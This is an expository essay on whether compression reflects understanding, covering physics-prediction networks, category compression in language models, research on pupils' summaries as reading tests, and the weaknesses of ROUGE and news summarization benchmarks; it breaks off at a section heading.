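The researchers then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions implied. Across five samples of simulated solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When the program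 was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

The network had therefore compressed planetary orbits very well without learning a single law of gravitation. This counts against the idea that a model that predicts well must have learned what produced the data. But it doesn't show that the network was like the stenographer, because the researchers tested it for Newton's laws, which Kepler didn't know either.

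Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for both. They found that the original network had only a rough map of space, partly because it represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to mark neighbouring symbols as close together. They gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, then varied how many past positions a network could use.

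A network given 100 past positions fitted a curve, as Kepler did, and the researchers could read the shape of the ellipse almost exactly from its internal values. A network given only two positions computed something like Newton's forces, and the researchers could read off the forces almost exactly, but the shape of the ellipse less well. The curve-fitting network made more accurate long-range predictions because it was less affected by noise.

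So the better predictor had the less explanatory model. Queloz and Beckmann's objective leads to the same result if the only data are orbits. Newton's laws do better when the data also include tides, comets and falling objects, because one set of laws covers them all, which is the kind of unification Friedman described. Sutskever could reasonably reply that text describes nearly everything, so a language model has more to gain from general principles than a network that sees only planets.

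The reply depends on whether broad data is enough, and other work on orbits suggests that networks often need help. Freeborn found that a network could track how far an orbit departs from a circle when he built in assumptions like Kepler's, but a simpler version gave no direct way to work out the orbit's shape from the observations. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues also trained a network that forecasts planetary motion to estimate angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, and its forecasts improved. They found, however, that better estimates of a physical quantity did not always make long-range forecasts more reliable.

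### One logical symbol and skills without words

The zip file compresses the wrong thing. The Sheffer stroke, the "not both" symbol in the student's logic proof, is a harder case because it compresses the right thing and still seems to make understanding worse. In 1917 Jean Nicod showed that a single axiom written with this symbol, ↑, was enough for the propositional logic of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. A system with one symbol and one axiom is extremely compact. But "A or B" becomes

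(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

and "A if and only if B" becomes, in the version that Queloz and Beckmann print, a string with twelve letters. A shorter version exists with six, but it is still much harder to read than the original.

They reply that their account counts the length of the data as well as the length of the model. The single symbol removes a few entries from a dictionary of connectives but makes almost every sentence longer, so the total is longer for everyday reasoning. Still, the fact that one connective is enough is a discovery for someone who wants to know how logic works. A compression can therefore show understanding of one subject and be a poor tool for another.

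This answers the objection about length well, but it reveals another problem in the account. Queloz and Beckmann use L(M) to stand for several advantages at once, including how easily people can remember a model and how easily they can work with it. The Sheffer stroke shows that these advantages don't always go together, since it makes the system shorter but harder to use. Longer sentences explain some of the difficulty, but even a six-letter string is hard to follow because the reader has to undo several layers of "not both". Similarly, a sentence that packs in every finding of a paper may be shorter than a paragraph but less useful to anyone who wants to apply the findings.

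Conversely, someone might understand without having compressed anything. Some skilled people can't state what they know. Aristotle described people with practical wisdom, who judge well in particular cases without applying explicit rules, and a master craftsman or an experienced judge may be similar. If their understanding has no short form, compression is not a general mark of understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann answer that a mental model can be tacit. A chess grandmaster's sense of a position shows in how she plays, even if she can't put it into words. A wise person can recognize what matters in a new moral problem without remembering every detail of every one she has faced, which suggests that she has kept something more general than a list of old cases. Queloz and Beckmann also count a sense of what a situation calls for as a kind of prediction. They say that social pressures push understanding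 towards short principles, but they don't claim that it always reaches them.

Most of this is convincing. Someone who handles new cases well can't be relying only on memory of old ones, so some kind of compression is likely. The broad use of "prediction" is less satisfactory. Almost any successful action involves some sense of what to do next, so it is hard to imagine a skill that would count against the account.

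Another example in the objection is chicken sexers, who learn to tell male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how. The grandmaster and the wise person can adapt to changed circumstances, but a chicken sexer may only be able to make this one distinction. Queloz and Beckmann could call this skill rather than understanding, since they separate the two elsewhere. Either way, someone who marks summaries will tend to underrate people like Grimm's inarticulate mechanic.

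### Whether language models compress more than people do

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models group things into categories. The word "bird" compresses information about thousands of species, but people still keep some detail within the category, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

The researchers took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how well each item fitted its category. They examined the embeddings of more than 40 models, which are the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. A clustering program grouped items with similar embeddings, using the same number of groups as people had.

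The models' groups agreed fairly well with the human ones. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.60. The embeddings matched human judgments of typicality less well. If a model represents birds as people do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is, but for most models the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. This result describes the word embeddings, not how the models would answer if asked which bird is more typical.

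To compare compression, Shani and colleagues gave each set of categories a score, L, where lower is better:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits an item's category gives about the item's identity. If eight animals are split into two groups of four, knowing an animal's group supplies 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify it. If each animal has its own group, knowing the group supplies all 3. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. The weight on distortion, β, is set to 1.

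The models' groups scored better than the human categories at every number of groups Shani and colleagues tried. They concluded that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because the extra detail helps them reason flexibly. They also found no correlation between the score and results on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. If they are right, better compression could even indicate worse understanding.

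The scoring method weakens this conclusion. The clustering program, k-means, reduces the distances between items and the centres of their groups as far as it can, and distortion measures those same distances. The human categories came from people who had never seen the embeddings. Groups fitted to a model's embeddings were almost bound to score better on them than groups made for other purposes, so the result is weak evidence that people compress less efficiently.

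Research on how languages divide up the world suggests that, by one measure, people do compress efficiently. The measure is how well a speaker's words balance simplicity against preserving information about what the speaker has in mind. According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), linguists have applied this trade-off to words for colours, grammatical person, words such as "this" and "that", and tense. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, report converging evidence that human categories come close to the best possible trade-off.

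Imel and Zaslavsky also tested language models on colour names. They gave the models random artificial naming systems and simulated passing these from one learner to the next. Like people, the models gradually made the systems more efficient. But only Gemini 2.0, a Google model, reproduced the wide range of efficient systems found among people, while the other models settled on simple ones. That gives some support to Shani and colleagues' suspicion that many models simplify more than people do, although the study covered only colour, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

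Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, challenge the finding that compression has nothing to do with performance. They estimated how much information a model's internal representations hold about the text it has just read and about the text that comes next. They count a model as compressing well if it keeps little about the earlier text beyond what helps predict the later text. Across 47 models, those that compressed better tended to do better on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

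Shani and colleagues scored groups of nouns, while Conklin and colleagues measured how models process running text, which is closer to what the models learn to do. The second result is therefore better evidence about compression in language models, though a correlation of 0.52 leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained.

Conklin and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.76, with a measure of what the models had kept, namely how well their representations distinguished answers people preferred from answers they rejected. As with Kepler and the stenographer, what the compression preserved mattered more than how efficient it was.

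## School pupils' summaries as a measure of reading comprehension

A teacher who marks a summary can see which points the pupil kept, but not how the pupil chose them. One pupil may have worked out how the points fit together, while another may have copied whichever sentences came first. *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (Kintsch and van Dijk, 1978) described how a reader gets from a text to its gist, and other researchers soon used this account to study how pupils summarise.

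### From a text to its gist

Kintsch and van Dijk break a text into propositions, units of meaning that each join a predicate, such as an action or a property, to the things it applies to. For example, "the students complained" becomes (COMPLAIN, STUDENT). One five-sentence paragraph they analyse contains 46 propositions. Readers link propositions a few at a time because working memory is small. Two propositions connect if they mention the same thing. If nothing connects, the reader has to look back or infer the missing link. Kintsch and Rawson point out that even working out whom a pronoun refers to can take an inference.

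Three rules then reduce the propositions to a gist. Deletion removes a proposition that the reader doesn't need for interpreting later ones. Generalization replaces several propositions with a broader one. Construction replaces several with a statement of the larger event they belong to. An invented passage gives work to all three:

> Maya put on her red coat. She packed apples, cheese and bread. She walked to the station, bought a ticket and took a train to the coast. A café there had promised her a job for the summer. The café had burned down in the night.

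Nothing later depends on the red coat, so the reader can delete it. The reader can replace the apples, cheese and bread with "food", and the walk, the ticket and the train with "she travelled to the coast". The promise of a job has to stay because it connects Maya to the fire. The summary is then "Maya packed food and travelled to the coast to start a summer job, but the café had burned down." The reader has also inferred why she made the journey, since the reason isn't stated in the passage.

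The reader can apply the rules again with a stricter standard of relevance. This removes the food and reduces the rest to "Maya lost her summer job because the café burned down." Another round might leave only a title, such as "A lost job".

Construction depends on knowledge outside the text. Someone who knew nothing about trains could not tell that buying a ticket is part of a journey. A summary therefore tests a pupil's general knowledge as well as their reading.

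The rules also don't define what is relevant. Kintsch and van Dijk say that depends on the reader's purpose. For example, someone who reads the *Decameron*, a collection of medieval stories, to learn about the role of women in fourteenth-century Italy would keep details that most people would drop. A pupil who reads for a purpose the teacher did not have in mind can lose marks for similar choices without having misunderstood anything.

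### What people remember of a text

Kintsch and van Dijk used their account to predict what people would recall. Suppose a proposition has a probability p of reappearing in someone's recall each time the reader processes it. If the reader processes it k times, the probability that it reappears is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Propositions connected to many others stay in working memory longer, so their k is higher. Statements in the gist get extra chances, each with a higher probability, m.

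Their example is the opening of a 1,300-word research report about police and bumper stickers. A teacher's students, who belonged to the Black Panther Party, complained that police kept giving them traffic tickets, and the teacher set out to test whether the party stickers on their cars were the reason. Kintsch and van Dijk simulated recall with p at 0.10 and m at 0.40, and a summary with p at 0.01 and m at 0.30. Their formulas then give these probabilities:

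| Statement | Times processed as a detail | Levels of the gist it belongs to | Chance of appearing in recall | Chance of appearing in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A discussion was lengthy | 1 | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Police and Black Panthers clashed | 5 | 0 | 41% | 5% |
| The teacher did a study | 1 | 3 | 81% | 66% |

Details almost vanish from the summary, while the central point usually survives.

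They compared the model with results from 87 university students who read the whole report. Each student wrote down everything they could remember, then wrote a summary of 60 to 80 words. One group did this immediately, another after a month and a third after three months. The model fitted five of the six sets of results well, all except immediate recall.

The content of the students' recall changed more than its length. Immediately after reading, 72% of what they wrote reproduced something in the text or its gist. After three months only 48% did, and plausible reconstructions and remarks about the report itself made up the difference. Still, only about 1% of their statements were errors. The summaries changed in the same way, but less.

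If people can fill gaps so accurately from general knowledge, a true statement in a summary need not come from the text, which is a problem for anyone who marks summaries. Kintsch and van Dijk counted every statement that matched the text as a reproduction, although some were probably reconstructions that happened to match, so the students may have remembered even less than the figures suggest.

Kintsch and van Dijk cite an experiment in which people summarized stories whose parts had been scrambled, and often put the events back in their usual order. Restoring the order is better evidence of understanding than accurately listing the events, because someone who merely copied sentences from top to bottom would have kept the scrambled order.

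### The habit of copying and deleting

Many pupils summarize a text by working through it in order. In *The Development of Plans for Summarizing Texts* (1983), Brown, Day and Jones asked pupils and university students to summarize long stories. The fifth and seventh graders (roughly 10 to 13 years old) used what the researchers called the copy-delete strategy: they took each piece of the text in turn, decided whether to keep it, and copied what they kept more or less word for word. Older high school pupils and university students combined material from different paragraphs, rearranged it by topic and put the gist in their own words.

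Brown and Day (1983), in *Macrorules for Summarizing Texts*, then measured how well 67 pupils and students used each rule. They rewrote two geography texts of about 500 words, one on deserts and one on noise, so that they knew in advance where each rule would apply. They also divided construction into two skills, selecting a paragraph's topic sentence and inventing one when the paragraph had none. Everyone read each text three times and could refer to it while writing two summaries, one of any length and one of 60 words.

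The table shows how often each group used a rule in the 60-word summaries when the text called for it.

| Rule | Fifth grade | Seventh grade | Tenth grade | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete trivial details | 95% | 93% | 91% | 95% |
| Replace a list with a category, if not deleting it | 52% | 51% | 82% | 85% |
| Select a topic sentence | 28% | 33% | 52% | 53% |
| Invent a topic sentence | 14% | 23% | 38% | 46% |

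Fifth graders leave trivia out of their summaries as reliably as university students do, so a marker can infer almost nothing about who wrote a summary from the absence of trivia. An invented topic sentence is a much better clue, because the university students included one over three times as often as the fifth graders. But age is only a rough proxy for understanding, since a fifth grader may see what a paragraph is about and not realize that a summary should say so.

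Two graduate students who taught writing, and whom Brown and Day treated as experts, invented topic sentences in 84% of the cases that called for one. But they scored no better than other students at selecting topic sentences, because they tended to combine two paragraphs under one sentence and the scoring gave credit for only one of the paragraphs. A marking scheme can therefore penalize the people who summarize best.

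The experts also struggled to describe their skill in the abstract, like Grimm's mechanic. Beforehand, they offered only general advice, such as to be concise and to include the main ideas. But when they talked aloud while working, they described most of the rules quite explicitly.

Twenty students at a two-year junior college, none with a diagnosed reading problem, handled topic sentences about as well as seventh graders. Brown and Day suspect that copying and deleting persists because it works well enough for teachers to accept the result as a summary, which gives pupils little reason to learn a harder method. Copying also earns high scores on some benchmarks for machine summaries. A pupil could produce a passable summary of the passage about Maya by copying its last two sentences word for word, and could choose them just because the important part of a story tends to come at the end.

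### When a summary understates what a pupil knows

A bad summary is also an uncertain measure of comprehension. *Strategic Difficulties in Summarizing Texts* (Winograd, 1983) compared 36 poor and 39 good eighth-grade readers with 37 adults. The participants read short passages, answered questions about them, wrote 60-word summaries and picked the five most important sentences in each passage.

Most of the poor readers knew what a summary is for. When Winograd asked, 69% of them mentioned important points or main ideas, the same share as the good readers. But the poor readers took 44% of the ideas in their summaries from the first quarter of the passage and only 13% from the last quarter, while the adults took 34% from the first quarter and 23% from the last.

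The same poor readers chose their five important sentences about equally from all four quarters of the text, so their summaries didn't follow their own judgement of what mattered. The correlation between how important a group thought a sentence was and how often the group's summaries included it was 0.19 for the poor readers, 0.60 for the good readers and 0.75 for the adults. One likely reason is that a pupil who starts copying at the top of the page soon reaches the word limit.

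The poor readers also judged differently from the adults. In a passage on nineteenth-century cities, they tended to pick sentences full of visual detail, and Winograd suggests that they chose what interested them. They agreed with one another fairly well, so they were not choosing at random.

Winograd then tested whether recognising what is important helps with reading in general. He measured how closely each pupil's ratings of importance matched the adults'. After controlling for scores on a non-verbal intelligence test, speed and accuracy in reading single words, and awareness of the task, this measure explained 16% of the variation in the quality of the pupils' summaries and 5% of the variation in their answers to multiple-choice questions on the passages.

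The larger figure partly reflects the method, because Winograd also judged the summaries by how closely they matched the adults' choices. The smaller figure is more convincing because the multiple-choice questions had right answers in the text. It suggests that summarizing and answering questions draw on a common ability only to a limited extent.

### Summaries and multiple-choice tests

In *An Examination of Summary Writing as a Measure of Reading Comprehension*, Head, Readence and Buss (1989) had seventh graders summarize a social studies text and take a multiple-choice test. The two measures overlapped very little in the kinds of comprehension they assessed. Interest in the topic, writing ability and training in how to summarize all had some influence on the summary scores.

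Head had been more favourable three years earlier, concluding in *Factors Affecting Summary Writing and Their Impact on Reading Comprehension Assessment* (1986) that summaries measure at least some of the same aspects of comprehension as multiple-choice questions and standardized tests. In the study, 53 seventh graders of average or better reading ability read five pages of their American history textbook, wrote a summary, wrote down everything they could recall, and answered 15 multiple-choice questions after a second reading.

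The two conclusions are compatible. If two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.3, for example, one researcher could truthfully report that they were related, and another that they shared only 9% of their variation (0.3 squared).

A small overlap could mean that summaries measure something other than comprehension. A pupil who understands the text but writes badly, or finds the topic dull, will get a low mark. The influence of writing ability and interest supports this interpretation. So does a 1986 study of fourth and fifth graders by K. Taylor, in which a standardized comprehension test did not accurately predict whether pupils could find and state the main idea in a written summary. Taylor concluded that summarizing needs language skills that may be more complex than those needed for reading.

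It could also mean that summaries measure something that multiple-choice questions do not. Yu (2005), in *Towards a Model of Using Summarization Tasks as a Measure of Reading Comprehension*, makes this objection to Head, Readence and Buss, and cites evidence that multiple-choice reading tests correlate only weakly with other reading tests as well. Each of Winograd's questions was about a single fact, so a pupil could answer them all without seeing how the facts connect or knowing what the passage was mainly about.

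High test scores may also help explain the weak correlation. Winograd's eighth graders averaged about 4 out of 5 on the multiple-choice questions, and when nearly everyone does well, the scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. Inconsistent marking can also weaken a correlation. According to Yu, a study by the language-testing researcher Andrew Cohen found that agreement between people marking the same summaries ranged from 0.56 to 0.94 for the total score and from −0.09 to 1.00 for single ideas, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

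Other comparisons have produced much closer matches. Yu reports a correlation of 0.80 between eighth graders' summaries and their scores on a cloze test, in which they filled in words missing from a text. The two measures share 64% of their variation, so summaries can overlap substantially with other measures of reading. The overlap seems to depend heavily on which test the summaries are compared with. Both main explanations are probably partly right, but the case against multiple choice is stronger when the questions cover isolated facts, while young pupils are still learning to write, which strengthens the case against summaries for them.

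### Separating reading from writing

Cohen points out that a summarizer needs reading skills to pick out the main information and writing skills to turn it into a coherent text. When the mark is low, the examiner can't tell which skills were weak. Critics of summary tasks call this "muddied measurement", and language testers have tried several ways to avoid this problem.

Yu had 157 Chinese undergraduates each read an English text of more than 2,000 words and summarize it in both English and Chinese. He also tested their English reading, their writing in both languages and their ability to translate.

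The English summaries got higher marks, even though the Chinese ones were much longer. But marks for the Chinese summaries were a better guide to how well the students read English. Copying may explain some of this. Students who wrote in English could copy phrases from the source, whereas those who wrote in Chinese had to put everything into other words. They could have translated sentence by sentence, but they would have needed to know what each sentence meant.

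Writing ability made no significant difference to the marks in either language. English reading was the only language skill that did, and it explained very little of the variation. The choice of text mattered about as much as English reading. Students found texts easier to summarize when they had a clear timeline or an opening paragraph that set out the main points. Much of the difference between good and bad summarizers seems to come from something other than reading or writing ability. Yu's results therefore weaken the complaint that summaries mostly test writing, at least for undergraduates, but they give little support to the claim that summaries mostly test reading.

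Yu also compared two marking templates, one drawn from experts' summaries and the other from students' summaries. The experts' template predicted reading ability better, and the students preferred it.

In *Testing Reading Through Summary* (2013), Lynda Taylor describes a summary completion task that removes most of the writing, because the examiner supplies a summary with gaps and the pupil fills them in. She first asked readers to recall a short story and a newspaper editorial, then built the summaries from what they remembered, so that the task would reflect what readers take away from a text. According to Yu, scores on her tasks correlated at above 0.73 with teachers' assessments and with a national English test.

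Those correlations are strong, but part of what a summary is supposed to show is whether pupils can decide what matters and in what order to say it, and in this task the summary's writer has already decided both. The poor readers in Winograd's study, who used up their words on the first quarter of a passage, might do much better on such a task, because the completed sentences would guide them to the end of the passage.

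Examiners have changed their minds about full summaries more than once. Candidates for the British civil service, army and navy wrote them before the First World War. Cambridge's examiners used them from the 1930s, dropped them from the Certificate of Proficiency in English in 1975, and brought back a reduced version in 2002. Owen (2023) described a university admissions task in which candidates read two short texts on one topic and combine them in no more than 100 words of their own. Copying is harder in this task because no sentence in either text covers both texts.

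The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization, has made summary writing one part of a wider reading assessment. *Automated Scoring of a Summary Writing Task Designed to Measure Reading Comprehension* (Madnani, Burstein and colleagues, 2013) describes the framework and an early program that scores the summaries using features based on the human markers' guide. Combining tasks makes sense given the small overlap that Head, Readence and Buss found. If summaries and questions measure different things, a pupil who does well on both has given better evidence of comprehension than one who does well on only one.

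Automatic scoring makes it easier to set summaries, but it matters which features the program scores. A program that gave marks for wording shared with the source text would favour copying and deleting over inventing topic sentences, which Brown and Day found to distinguish older and more expert writers.

### Summarizing as a way of learning

Teachers also set summaries because they expect pupils to learn from writing them. *Learning from Writing* describes an experiment that compares summaries of 200 to 250 words with analytic essays. It treats the summary as a way to make students review new material, while the essay requires them to rework the material to support an interpretation. The difference matters because a pupil can review a text by copying from it, but can't defend an interpretation that way.

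Yu cites a 1989 review by Pressley and colleagues, which found that training in summarizing improved elementary school children's reading comprehension. The evidence from adult learners of English is weaker. In one experiment Yu describes, seven students who learned to summarize gained an average of 7 points on the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, while 14 who used commercial preparation materials gained an average of 13. The difference was not statistically significant.

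A second comparison by the same researchers is more encouraging, though it can't show that summarizing caused students to gain more. Over nine months of English classes, 61 students who said they had used summarizing skills in class gained 61 points, and 25 who said they never had gained 42. The students weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so the ones who summarized may have had better teachers or worked harder.

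If summarizing a text helps people understand it, summaries are harder to use as tests of reading comprehension. Yu suggests that pupils who write a summary first may do better on multiple-choice questions straight afterwards, because writing it makes them concentrate on the main ideas. A summary would then be evidence of what a pupil understood after writing it, which could be more than the pupil understood after reading.

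### When a machine could have written the summary

American schools now commonly assess pupils by asking them to read a text and write about it, according to *Exploring the contribution of core academic language and reading comprehension skills*. All the experiments above rest on the assumption that the pupils wrote their own summaries. Teachers who set a summary as homework can no longer assume this, because any pupil with access to a language model can get a fluent one in seconds.

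In the earlier example, half of 100 people understand a text. Good summaries come from 90% of those who understand it and 10% of those who do not, so a person who writes a good summary has a 90% chance of understanding the text. The result changes if these people are pupils, 60% of each group hand in a machine's summary, and the machine's summaries are always good. Of the 50 who understand the text, 30 use the machine and 18 of the other 20 write a good summary themselves, for a total of 48 good summaries. Of the 50 who do not, 30 use the machine and 2 of the other 20 write a good summary themselves, for a total of 32. A good summary now raises the probability of understanding from 50% to only 60%.

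A poor summary is as informative as it was when nobody used a machine. Every poor summary is a pupil's own work. Two pupils who understand the text and 18 who do not hand one in, so the probability that its writer understood is still 10%. The teacher can still use homework to find some of the pupils who need help, but will miss most of them, because 32 of the 50 who do not understand hand in good summaries.

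The figures would be worse if pupils who don't understand a text are more likely to use a machine, which seems plausible. If 80% of them did and nobody else did, 41 of the 50 who don't understand would hand in a good summary, compared with 45 of those who do. A good summary would then be almost no evidence of understanding.

The original figures apply again when pupils write in class without devices. They can still copy from the source, so the teacher also needs a text that doesn't contain its own summary. Brown and Day made some of their paragraphs this way by removing the topic sentence.

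## News summarization benchmarks: high scores from copied sentences

Brown and Day suspected that pupils keep copying and deleting because teachers accept the results. Researchers who build summarization software similarly rewarded copying. For years they tested their systems mainly on news articles and scored each summary by counting the words it shared with a reference text. By that score, a program that copied an article's first three sentences did slightly better than one of the best neural networks of 2017.

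### From a reading test to a summarization benchmark

CNN/Daily Mail, the best-known collection of articles for testing summaries, began as a test of machine reading. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, wanted about a million questions on real texts, far more than people could write by hand. They collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. Both websites summarized each article in a few bullet points, and the researchers made questions by removing one name at a time from these points. For the question "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says," the system had to find the producer's name in the article.

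A program could guess some answers without the article. If asked what saccharin might help to beat, a program that had seen enough Daily Mail headlines would answer "cancer". Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced every name with a code such as "ent193" and reshuffled the codes each time. Since background knowledge no longer helped, they concluded that the test "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

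Others soon doubted this. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016), Chen, Bolton and Manning built simple systems that correctly answered 73.6% of the CNN questions and 76.6% of the Daily Mail ones. They believed these scores were close to the highest possible. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, cites their work as evidence that the task needs only limited reasoning.

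In *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016), Ramesh Nallapati and colleagues put the collection's bullet points back together and treated them as the summary that a system should produce. This gave them 286,817 training articles with summaries of several sentences, whereas most previous collections had only one-sentence summaries. CNN/Daily Mail became the standard benchmark for summarization, although nobody had written the bullet points for that purpose.

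### What ROUGE counts

Nobody could read and mark thousands of summaries each time a researcher changed a system, so researchers used a program to score them. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced measures that compare a machine's summary with a reference, a summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words they share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both, even if other words come in between.

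Suppose the reference is "the drug helped younger patients but not older patients", and a system writes "the drug helped older patients but not younger patients". This reverses the meaning, but both sentences contain the same nine words, so the single-word overlap is 100%. The system's sentence also contains six of the reference's eight pairs of adjacent words, or 75%, missing only "helped younger" and "not older". The longest series of words that appears in the same order in both sentences is "the drug helped patients but not patients", which has seven of the nine words, or 78%.

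When two summaries differ in length, researchers usually combine two figures. Precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's summary. The combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The summary "the drug helped younger patients" would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 5 in 9, so its F1 for single words would be 71%. It is true but incomplete, and it scores well below the summary that reverses the finding.

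A correct summary can also score zero on ROUGE. If the trial divided younger from older patients at age seventy, "Benefits appeared only in people under seventy" is correct, but it scores zero on all three measures because it shares no words with the reference.

The same thing happens with real articles. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) discusses a CNN investigation of people smugglers who offered migrants discounts for bringing more passengers. The reference summary says that the investigation "uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". The paper notes that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would also be a valid summary, but would score zero against that reference.

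### The first three sentences

See and colleagues built a network that could either write a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. It gave each possible next word, w, the probability

P(w) = g × P_vocabulary(w) + (1 − g) × P_copy(w)

where g is how strongly the network leans towards writing its own words at that point. Suppose g is 0.17, the vocabulary gives the word "thwart" a probability of 1%, and the copying mechanism gives it 60%. The total is then about 50%, almost all of it from copying.

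Copying made the summaries more accurate. An article on Nigeria's 2015 election reported that the new president's administration was confident it could thwart criminals. The new network got this right, but a network without the copying mechanism had trouble with the rare word "thwart" and wrote that the administration was confident it could "destabilize" the economy.

Its scores were much better too, but See and colleagues also scored the first three sentences of each article as if they were a summary.

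| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without copying | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 |
| See and colleagues' best network | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
| First three sentences | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |

Systems that selected whole sentences did little better. *SummaRuNNer* (2016) describes a network of this kind. On a version of the collection that replaced names with codes, the network scored 39.6 on ROUGE-1 and 35.3 on ROUGE-L, while the first three sentences of each article scored 39.2 and 35.5.

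Three copied sentences can score so well because reporters put the most important information first, a layout that journalists call the inverted pyramid. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick out the most important sentences in 100 of the articles. Nearly 60% of the choices came from the first third of an article and about 15% from the last third. See and colleagues found that their summaries scored higher when the network received roughly the first 20 sentences of an article than when it received twice as much.

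The bullet points are also hard to predict. The articles average 39 sentences, so there are many reasonable ways to choose three or four points, and even more ways to word them. A system's safest strategy is therefore to copy the opening sentences. This advantage remains even on METEOR, a measure that gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases, where the first three sentences scored 22.21 and the network scored 18.72.

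The network learned to rely heavily on copying. When it wrote summaries, its average g was 0.17, and it copied whole sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the journalists. It reworded sports reports most often, where so many bullet points say that one side beat another by a certain score that it could learn the pattern.

A rule that copies three sentences understands nothing about Nigeria or tennis, so a ROUGE score of about 40 on this benchmark is almost no evidence that a system understands the articles it summarizes. It is no evidence against understanding either, because the experts in Brown and Day's study, who combined paragraphs and invented topic sentences, would probably also have scored below the copied sentences.

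### What the audits found

By 2019, systems still scored only slightly higher than simply copying an article's first three sentences. Kryściński and colleagues compared the summaries from 13 systems with both the reference summaries and the articles' first three sentences. All 13 systems' summaries overlapped more with the first three sentences. See and colleagues' network, for instance, had a ROUGE-1 score of 39.53 against the references and 58.15 against the first three sentences.

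They also tested whether ROUGE agreed with human readers. Five judges rated each system's summaries of 100 articles for relevance, factual consistency, fluency and coherence. These ratings had almost no correlation with the ROUGE scores (between 0.03 and 0.08), and using ten references for each article instead of one did not help. ROUGE was somewhat better at ranking the systems, with correlations of about 0.3.

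The references are only part of the problem, because people also disagree about an article's main points. Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to summarize each of 100 articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, but three or more people agreed on an average of only 0.6 sentences per article. That figure rose to 1.4 when everyone's summary had to answer the same three questions. This fits Kintsch and van Dijk's view that relevance depends on the reader's purpose. A low score may therefore show only that a system's summary covered different points from the journalist's.

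ROUGE also misses factual errors. Kryściński and colleagues checked 200 summaries by systems that write their own sentences and found factual errors in 60. In one article, a teacher tackled a 16-year-old who had opened fire at a school, but the system wrote that the teacher had opened fire. As in the example of the drug and the older patients, nearly all the summary's words came from the article.

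A second benchmark, XSum, prevents systems from copying the reference summary by removing it from the article. It contains 226,711 BBC articles, and the reference for each is its opening sentence. Brown and Day had similarly removed topic sentences from paragraphs so that pupils had to work out the point. But a BBC article's opening sentence often contains a name or date that appears nowhere else in the article, so a system can't supply that detail, however well it understands the rest.

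In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) measured how often summaries included material their articles did not support. They took 500 XSum articles with five summaries each, four by neural networks and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators marked every unsupported word, and a summary counted as unfaithful only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

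| Author of the summary | Any unsupported content | Distorts the article | Adds outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neural networks | 73–79% | 17–20% | 63–72% |
| Journalists | 77% | 7% | 73% |

The journalists added outside information slightly more often than the networks did, but theirs was presumably true. Annotators checked the networks' unfaithful summaries against other sources and found that more than 90% were false, even for the best network. The networks had apparently learned to add details, as BBC summaries do, but had no way to determine which details were correct. In one summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor of London. The article was about the Conservative Zac Goldsmith, who had only become a candidate. The summary still scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, about 50% above that network's average.

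The journalists and the networks both add what looks like background knowledge, so a reader who sees only the summary can't tell which additions are true. Maynez and colleagues think summarizers should be free to add true background information.

ROUGE scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.20 with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness. A measure based on entailment had a higher correlation, 0.43. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and a program can learn to estimate this from examples. Maynez and colleagues used such a program to choose the best of the four networks' summaries for each article. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for the best single network to 31.5%, while the ROUGE-1 score fell from 38.4 to 35.9.

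They also saw that a system could exploit this measure by copying the article's first sentence. An article always entails its own first sentence, so the summary would look perfectly faithful.

Their annotations are still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, includes 1,250 XSum summaries in a test of whether a model can tell a supported summary from an unsupported one. Words shared with the article are less of a clue to support in XSum than in CNN/Daily Mail, because even faithful XSum summaries mostly use new wording.

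### Summaries that readers preferred

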